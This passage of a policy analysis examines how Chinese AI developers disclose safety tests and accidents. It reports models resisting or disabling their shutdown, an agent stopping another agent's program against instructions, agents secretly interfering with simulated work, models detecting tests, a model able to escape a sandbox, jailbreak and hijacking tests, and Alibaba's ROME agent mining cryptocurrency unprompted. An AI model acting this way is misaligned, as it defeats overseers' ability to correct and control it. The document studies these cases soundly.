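It is less clear whether the developer has to tell the logistics company. The measures require a contractor to inform its client, but these two companies have no contract. The harm, if any, was to the logistics company's server, so that company would have the more obvious duty to report, but it can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. If it later found traces of the intrusion, it might suspect a crime and call the police, who would then look for a human hacker.

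Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| What is different | Who must hear of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and lost business cost the logistics company 6 million yuan | The CAC's provincial office | 4 hours |
| The cost is 25 million yuan | The provincial office, then the national CAC | 4 hours, then 1 more |
| The server controls critical infrastructure, which stops for 15 minutes | The police and the department that protects it | 1 hour |
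| The files contain state secrets | Whichever authority the secrecy rules name | Not in the measures |
| The server is in Singapore | Possibly nobody in China | None |

The Singapore server example relies on Inside Privacy's reading that the measures appear to cover only incidents within China's borders. If that reading is right, the accidents that foreigners have most reason to care about are among those least certain to be reported to a Chinese regulator. A developer whose own network was also disrupted might still have to report that disruption.

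Even a complete report could leave out much of what a safety researcher would want to know. It must cover the cause, the weaknesses involved and the likely course of events, and a good engineer would describe the agent's behaviour under these headings. But none of them requires the company to say which model was under test, whether it had done something similar before, whether it tried to hide what it was doing, or whether the company already sells a version of it to the public. The company also wouldn't have to report an agent that escaped its test environment but was stopped before it reached anyone else.

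In the original version of the case, the public would most likely learn nothing. The developer has no evident duty to tell the CAC, and it can argue that it had no duty to warn the logistics company either. If that argument is correct, its silence is not concealment. The developer could choose to publish an account of the accident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. It would have to leave out any flaw in someone else's software that still had no fix, and it would be admitting the accident to officials, customers and competitors who had not asked about it.

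## Counting what Chinese developers publish about safety

No known Chinese law requires AI developers to publish their safety test results, so each company largely decides what the public sees. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted how often the leading companies publish any. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad.

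The researchers looked for a published safety result that they could match to the specific model and found one for 31 releases, a disclosure rate of 3.6%. Nine releases (1.1% of all releases) had a result at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only after the model was available. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

That leaves 13 releases (857 − 31 − 813). Their developers presumably published some safety information, such as a description of their testing or a score for a whole family of models, but no result for the specific model. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate only to 5.1%.

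### Flagships, small variants and old models

The disclosure rate depends heavily on which models are in the denominator. Developers often follow a flagship with several smaller or specialised versions, and each counts as much as the flagship. A model from 2021 that hardly anyone still uses also counts equally. A company that tests its flagship thoroughly, publishes the results and then releases nine small variants without separate results would have a disclosure rate of 10%.

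A count of flagships from 2025 and 2026 would be more useful, but SemiAnalysis's totals are not enough to produce one. Suppose each of the nine companies released five flagships in those two years, or 45 in all. Their disclosure rate could be anywhere from zero to 69%, depending on how many of the 31 published results were for those models. The headline figure of 3.6% is therefore very weak evidence about the models that matter most.

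The figure for results at launch is harder to explain away. Even if all nine results were for the 45 flagships, four out of five flagships would have been released without one. If we counted only three flagships per company, the share would still be two out of three.

The count also ended too early to include an unusually frank disclosure by MiniMax about its M4 model, launched in early December 2026. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that the company said M4 could break modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. MiniMax also said the model could combine software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. MiniMax kept some capabilities out of the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited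 set of Chinese research institutions.

The Global Times article doesn't make clear whether M4 attacked those systems without being told to or because MiniMax's engineers had set it that task. The first would mean MiniMax volunteered a near miss, and the second that this was a successful test. Either way, a company takes a precaution when it withholds a capability after its own tests reveal a danger. Adding M4 to the count would raise the disclosure rate from 3.6% to 3.7%, so a single important release barely changes such an average.

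### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on a broader set of safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six domains covering 37 indicators. They judged companies against absolute standards but chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the seven was Zeng Yi, the Beijing professor who has warned that AI could cause human extinction.

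Three of the nine companies are Chinese:

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall | D- | D- | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade was unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported promising signs that some of the weaker companies might close the gap with the leaders by the next edition, but Zhipu and DeepSeek did not. An American company, xAI, and a French one, Mistral, also failed, so poor grades are not limited to China.

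The risk assessment grades are meant to measure the tests a company has carried out, but the experts could see only what was public or what the company had told the institute. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests thoroughly in private and ignores surveys would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. DeepSeek may be partly in that position. It has reportedly evaluated frontier risks in private, but according to Digitimes, outsiders don't know the scope or timing of that evaluation.

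Information sharing seems closest to the question of concealment, but only one of its ten indicators is about reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. Five others are about whether a company takes part in particular voluntary schemes, statements and surveys, including the institute's own survey and a reporting process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. So a Chinese company could score badly on information sharing without having hidden anything.

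Even the indicator on incidents mixes accidents with other matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) includes in its evidence China's 2023 rules on deepfake services, which require providers to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and promptly report to the CAC. This reporting duty concerns what people use AI to make rather than what an AI agent does by itself.

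The experts' comments are more useful than the letter grades. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The experts thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". They also asked all three to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. Such policies matter for concealment because insiders exposed both the SARS figures in Beijing and the falsified records at Fukushima.

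The experts also credited Zhipu with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Zhipu has done more since the evidence cutoff in June. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a large investment in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model.

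Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, supports the complaint that Chinese developers are passive about safety. It found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several interviewees partly blamed American restrictions on computing power, which they argued can undermine safety.

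### High-risk models without names

Some Chinese safety results are public but don't identify the model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI.

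In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models, which it had tested on writing code. Nine were Alibaba's, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated the risk from two models as high, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. But as Ding notes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the reported results are anonymous. A software company that relies on one of the 15 models generally can't tell whether it was rated high risk.

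CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name, produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, in which 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

There may be a good reason for leaving out the names. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part, and for the 2026 round it invited companies to register their models, promising a certificate and published results. Companies might stay away if a bad result could embarrass them in public. For much the same reason, aviation authorities promise confidentiality to pilots who report near misses.

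Officials are probably better informed than the public. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's report had four authors, who came from the academy itself, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. So parts of the Chinese state have either seen the names or could easily ask for them, while customers in China and abroad have not seen them.

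The scope of CAICT's testing is also hard to follow from outside. The first round covered traits such as "appeal for power", but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Ding concluded that the tests were shrinking, then corrected himself after finding the detailed coding results. In July 2026 the authorities began building another safety benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

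The SemiAnalysis count can't account for CAICT's anonymous test results, because nobody can match them to specific models. A release that CAICT tested and found dangerous could still be among the 813 with no disclosure.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which had received the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies, published a 12-page summary of a policy on systemic risks. TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) ("DeepSeek releases AI systemic risk management policy") quotes the company describing the policy as an internal framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

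DeepSeek distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, and its strongest models face stricter review before open release"), gives the example of a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to, which differs from one that is both able and inclined. DeepSeek therefore evaluates both capabilities and tendencies, and also checks whether its safeguards work.

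A model needs one approval to run on DeepSeek's website and programming interface, and another before the company releases its weights. DeepSeek can filter requests on its own servers, but a downloaded model doesn't include those filters, so the company will test every model intended for open release without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) mentions an outside test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more than three times as often without the filters.

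For open releases, DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Capability in the area concerned | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
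| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services | Committee approval, and a written internal finding that the remaining risk is well short of the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek releases AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open-sourcing high-risk models").

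The tiers are weak because they measure a model against its competitors. In an invented example, the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although its hacking skill hasn't changed.

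One argument for this approach is that a slightly worse hacking tool adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. But each company can then justify its release by pointing to the previous company's, so models across the field can gradually become dangerous even if no single release adds much risk. The red lines might prevent this, since they are meant to mark an absolute limit, but DeepSeek requires that extra analysis only from L2 upwards.

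The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that outside experts may join when necessary. Most of the people who decide whether a release is safe will therefore work for the company that wants to release it. The committee may also be partly a response to the April 2026 rules on ethics committees.

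None of the detailed accounts of the policy mentions a promise to report accidents to the public or the authorities. Yicai Global and Phoenix both describe records of the decision to release an L3 model, but these are internal. DeepSeek published only a summary, so the full policy may include a procedure for incidents, and the company's legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents apply regardless. Still, outsiders have no better way to find out whether a DeepSeek model has escaped from a test than they had before 3 December.

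The policy is a real change for a company that the Future of Life Institute marked down five months earlier for having no published framework. Whether it has any effect should become clearer when a model reaches L3. Liu doubts that any company's voluntary commitments can be relied on when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### The commitments of December 2024

DeepSeek had already made safety promises in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by the industry alliance that works with CAICT. The companies promised to set up teams or structures to manage safety risks, to test models before release by trying to make them misbehave, and to protect data. They also promised to be more open about their safety work and what their models can and cannot do.

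Those commitments were broad, and a company could claim to have met them whether it had done a lot or a little. DeepSeek's new policy is narrower but easier to check. If the company releases the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones at hacking, others can ask to see the finding that justified the release. But DeepSeek has not promised to share that finding, and it could change the policy.

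The SemiAnalysis count combines nearly four years of releases from before the signatories promised openness with less than two years of releases from after, so it is a poor test of whether they kept that promise. Separate rates for the two periods would be a fairer test. If the rate rose from 1% to 8%, for example, the commitments might have done some good even though the average remained very low.

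Some readers may suspect that such promises are meant mainly for foreign audiences. The Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in 2025 about China's AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. It judged that official support for the association probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority was innovation and growth. But even companies that sign for the sake of appearances may have to hire people to carry out what they signed.

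### What a low disclosure rate proves

At least some of the 813 releases without a disclosure must have gone through the security assessment that public chatbots need before launch, but that assessment is mostly about content. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in the ChinAI newsletter, says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", and does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. We therefore can't assume that developers are testing thoroughly for dangerous behaviour without publishing the results.

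Chinese companies also have reasons to keep quiet that have little to do with how careful they are. Experts told Digitimes that the authorities are alert to threats from AI, and that companies stay discreet to avoid damaging confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said American companies, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. If careful and careless Chinese companies have the same reason to say nothing, their silence is only weak evidence of poor precautions. It is still some evidence, because a company that expects to publish its results has more reason to test well.

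The low rate is even weaker evidence that developers hide accidents, because a safety test is not an accident. Even CAICT's decision to withhold names doesn't show that anyone hid an accident, since a poor score means that a model could do harm, not that it has. A customer would have good reason to feel deceived if a developer assured them that its model was safe while knowing it had been rated high-risk, but no such case is publicly known.

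The low rate makes accidents harder to discover. Safety reports are one of the few places where a company might mention a near miss during testing, as MiniMax may have done with M4. Suppose near misses could become public only through these reports, and were equally likely with any of the 857 models. Then the chance that a near miss would become public, d in the earlier formula, would be at most 3.6%. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a near miss had occurred should lower that figure only to about 49% after hearing nothing. In reality, d is probably higher for flagships, which seem more likely to come with a safety report, and higher still for open-weight models, because outsiders can test them.

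## Testing Chinese models from outside

Once a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, other people can test the model's safety, even if the developer publishes no safety results. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where developers share their models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. To check their setup, they reproduced results that Z.ai had published on two standard tests.

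A downloaded model doesn't change, so a laboratory in another country can repeat a test and check the result. Downloading also lets testers separate two kinds of safeguard. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter requests and answers on their own servers. The downloaded model comes without those server filters, so testers can measure the effect of the training alone. With a closed model, only the company can switch the filters off. CAISI measured the full abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on versions without filters, which presumably required the companies' consent.

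### When the weights stay on the developer's servers

If a model is available only as an online service, the tester usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. The developer can see the tests, change the model partway through them or close the tester's account. Other laboratories may be unable to repeat the tests a month later, because the developer may have changed the model without changing its name.

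Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They explained that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability therefore came from a single set of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

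Outsiders may face such limits more often as Chinese models improve. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek might offer its most capable models only online under its new risk policy. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for foreigners to check how careful the developers are.

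One advantage of online testing is that it examines the product as most customers use it. CAISI warns that its results for GLM-5.2, especially on safeguards, might have been different on Z.ai's own service.

### CAISI's reports on Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

CAISI's findings on the safeguards of GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

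CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting malicious instructions in the material the model was working on. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

A model's weak spots matter more if the model is more capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. So GLM-5.2 would have been less useful to a hacker than the best American models, but it was probably the most capable model that anyone could download at the time.

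Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same test a few weeks later. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% rather than 21%, so differences of a few points probably mean little. UK AISI and CAISI also let K3 attack a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran without their filters, so the scores compare hacking ability rather than willingness to hack.

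CAISI's latest report on DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. That is a good reason to prefer outside tests to a developer's own numbers, but the report did not test safeguards, so it is not evidence about precautions.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek has since replaced all of its models in that test. NIST's publication list showed no newer CAISI report on DeepSeek or Moonshot in early December 2026, though it included one on GLM-5.3.

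### DeepSeek models that resist being shut down

Two Chinese groups have filled part of this gap, and both examined whether people can reliably switch off a DeepSeek model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August. Concordia tested it for biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and help with cyberattacks. It compared the model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

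V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The filters therefore prevented about seven in ten cases.

The rest of the assessment was more reassuring about V4 Pro's capabilities than its safeguards. The model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas, and it was much safer than the April version. But when Concordia used jailbreaks that it adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. An earlier test by FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

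Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a smaller and newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that agent alone.

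The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, which is also how Fangcun's researchers explained it. This seems less alarming than a model that resists being switched off no matter what people tell it. But few users would think to tell an agent to let itself be switched off, and an agent that ignores an instruction about someone else's program could cause an accident without any wish to survive.

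Concordia also runs a risk monitor that helps show whether such problems are getting better or worse. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how the platform tracks models from 15 developers, including American ones, for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It applies the same measures each time, unlike single tests by different groups. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends cover the whole field, so they are not evidence about China in particular.

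### Chinese models that matched American ones

American models have not always done better. Stanford University's HELM Safety, a set of safety benchmarks, gave DeepSeek's R1 an average score of 0.87 out of 1, slightly above the 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 0.91 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.98. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap between R1 and GPT-5 came from one of the five component tests, HarmBench, on which R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 0.98. On the other four tests, R1 was never more than 0.03 behind.

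In November 2025 Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, tested several models with about 300 prompts each. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports that MiniMax's M2 gave a safe response more than 99% of the time, as did Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5. M2 and Claude also resisted every jailbreak, while GPT-4.5 resisted 97%. Other Chinese models did worse. DeepSeek's resisted 87% of the jailbreaks, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42%, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models 32%. The Chinese models varied so much that an average would describe none of them well.

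*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* is the most direct comparison of how models behave as agents. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve American and Chinese models 20 times each through the same simulated research job to see how often they would interfere with the work without permission. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered in 11 runs and hid it once. DeepSeek V4 interfered in 8 runs, between GPT-5.5 (7) and Claude Opus 4.6 (13), and disclosed it every time.

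Twenty runs are too few to rank the models. DeepSeek's 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 61% (95% confidence interval). Lynch and colleagues also designed the simulation by looking for failures in particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models may have done better partly because the test wasn't tailored to them. Still, the results don't support the idea that Chinese agents behave worse as a group.

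### Filters and the testers' interests

Some of these comparisons are fairer than others:

| Test | Filters | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2's safeguards | On for the American models, none for the Chinese ones | An agency of a rival government |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3's hacking ability | Off for the American models | The same agency and its British counterpart |
| Concordia on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested with and without | A consultancy that DeepSeek paid |
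| Fangcun on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Whatever DeepSeek uses on its public service | A group without funding or special access from DeepSeek |

CAISI treated the two countries' models differently because it tested each as a member of the public could use it, and someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home has no filters. This is the right comparison for a person worried about misuse, but it can be badly misleading for judging whether Z.ai trains its models as carefully as OpenAI does. Suppose two models would each comply with 30% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches four-fifths of those. A tester who leaves the filter on for only one model will report 6% for that model and 30% for the other, although both developers trained their models equally well.

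Releasing a model without filters does seem to be a safety decision that the developer should answer for. But this is a criticism of open weights, and it also applies to American developers who release open-weight models.

CAISI also has interests of its own. Its mission now includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the agency's new name. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the trade outlet GovConExec quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

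Politics can also delay a result. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do. Political interests may therefore affect which results are published, and when, more than they affect the scores. CAISI did publish GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking, which it probably would have left out if it were producing propaganda. Because the models' weights are public, a Chinese laboratory that suspects bias can repeat many of the tests, though some of CAISI's question sets are private.

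Concordia, by contrast, is a consultancy with some reason to please DeepSeek, which commissioned the V4 Pro assessment. However, the two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. A developer that expected terrible results might never have ordered the test, but the 40% figure is hardly flattering. Fangcun, which took no money from the company, arrived at a similar figure for a different model, which is some reassurance that the payment did not make Concordia lenient.

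Holistic AI sells tools for managing AI risks, so it gains if businesses want to use Chinese models but worry about their safety. Its results fit that commercial interest, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test but doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

### Models that notice the test

Even an impartial tester can get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. Neo Research, an independent laboratory in Singapore, used a version of an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty.

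Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%, so the problem is not unique to Chinese models. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told the South China Morning Post that Western companies such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability.

It is less clear how often the models changed their behavior. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' announcement of a talk by Neo, describes the 60% as the share of test instances in which Kimi K2.6 showed awareness of being tested, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior.

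If a model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested, the test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it notices in 60% of trials and always behaves well in those. If the tester finds bad behaviour in 12% of all trials, every case must come from the other 40%, so the rate when the model doesn't notice is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%. But testers can't assume that noticing makes a model look safer. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. A model might misbehave more in a test because it treats the situation as a game.

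Concordia and Fangcun both reported that the DeepSeek models often appeared to detect that they were being tested, and Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown trials. The 40% and 39% figures may therefore overstate or understate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. They are much stronger evidence that it can occur at all.

The problem is just as serious for Chinese regulators. Public chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch, and the assessment is useful only if a model answers customers the way it answered the examiners.

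### What a released model reveals about its developer

These tests bear mainly on one of the four statements in the accusation against China, that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than their systems need. The evidence supports this for some developers. Z.ai released a model that never refused to build attacks in CAISI's trials, and published no safeguard results of its own. DeepSeek released a model that often interfered with its shutdown, and Concordia's assessment appeared three months after the release. But MiniMax's M2 did as well as the best American models in Holistic AI's test, and DeepSeek made V4 Pro much safer between April and August. Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before release.

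The tests are weaker evidence about whether China is worse than the United States. The strongest American models usually refuse dangerous requests more often than Chinese models do, but part of that gap comes from filters. When testers put models from both countries through the same agent simulation, the Chinese models ranked in the middle.

Outside tests provide no evidence about whether the Chinese state ranks speed above safety, and almost none about concealment. A downloaded model comes with no record of what earlier versions did inside the company. A model might have broken out of a test environment in March and received extra training in April, and a tester who downloaded it in May would see only the improved behaviour. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's accident in July happened inside a private research environment, before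 any point when outsiders might have audited the model.

Outside testers can, however, see near misses in their own tests and report them without the developer's permission. For example, Thorbecke cites Frontier Security's finding that Kimi K3 exploited a flaw in its test environment. A model that does this in an outsider's test may well have done it in its developer's tests too, so such a finding is a reason to raise p, the chance that an accident happened during development. It doesn't show whether one happened, or whether anyone at the company kept quiet about it.

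## Tracing how known Chinese AI accidents came to light

Outside tests can't show what went wrong while a company was training a model, or what happened to the people who later used it. For that we need accounts of particular events. We have enough detail on six Chinese cases from 2025 and 2026 to examine who revealed them and how long it took.

| Case | What happened | Who revealed it | Delay | Signs of suppression |
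|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Users' chats lay open on the internet | A foreign security firm | Probably 23 days at most | None known |
| Xiaomi SU7 crash, 29 March 2025 | Three students died just after the driver took over from driver assistance | The press and a victim's family, then the company | 3 days | None known, though the parties dispute some facts |
| Alibaba's ROME agent, date unpublished | An agent in training mined cryptocurrency without instructions | Its developers | Unknown | None known |
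| Wuhan robotaxis, reported in 2026 | Many vehicles failed together | It happened in public | Little or none | Unclear |
| OpenClaw agent, February and March 2026 | Officials warned of its risks | Regulators | No specific accident | No specific accident |
| MiniMax's M4, December 2026 | A model showed that it could attack company systems | Its developer | Unknown | None known, but important details are missing |

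The Xiaomi crash and the Alibaba agent fit the definition of an AI accident best. The DeepSeek leak was an ordinary computer security failure, but it shows how DeepSeek reacted when an outsider had the evidence.

### What developers volunteered

A team linked to Alibaba made the clearest admission. Its technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes ROME, an agent that writes code and carries out other multi-step tasks. In a passage about training data, the researchers say they met urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

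The researchers first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured server. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs recorded the agent opening an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverting processors from training to mining. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and they weren't needed for its tasks.

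This was an accident rather than a near miss because the mining wasted computing power and raised the company's costs. The researchers responded by building a system to provoke similar misbehaviour in agents and by training on examples of agents completing such tasks safely. They wrote that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and asked other researchers to pay attention to the problem.

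A company that reports an accident no outsider had discovered provides evidence against concealment. This evidence comes from only one team, which had a reason to tell the story because the accident explains why its safety training was necessary. But the team could have described the same training without mentioning the firewall if it had wanted to hide the accident.

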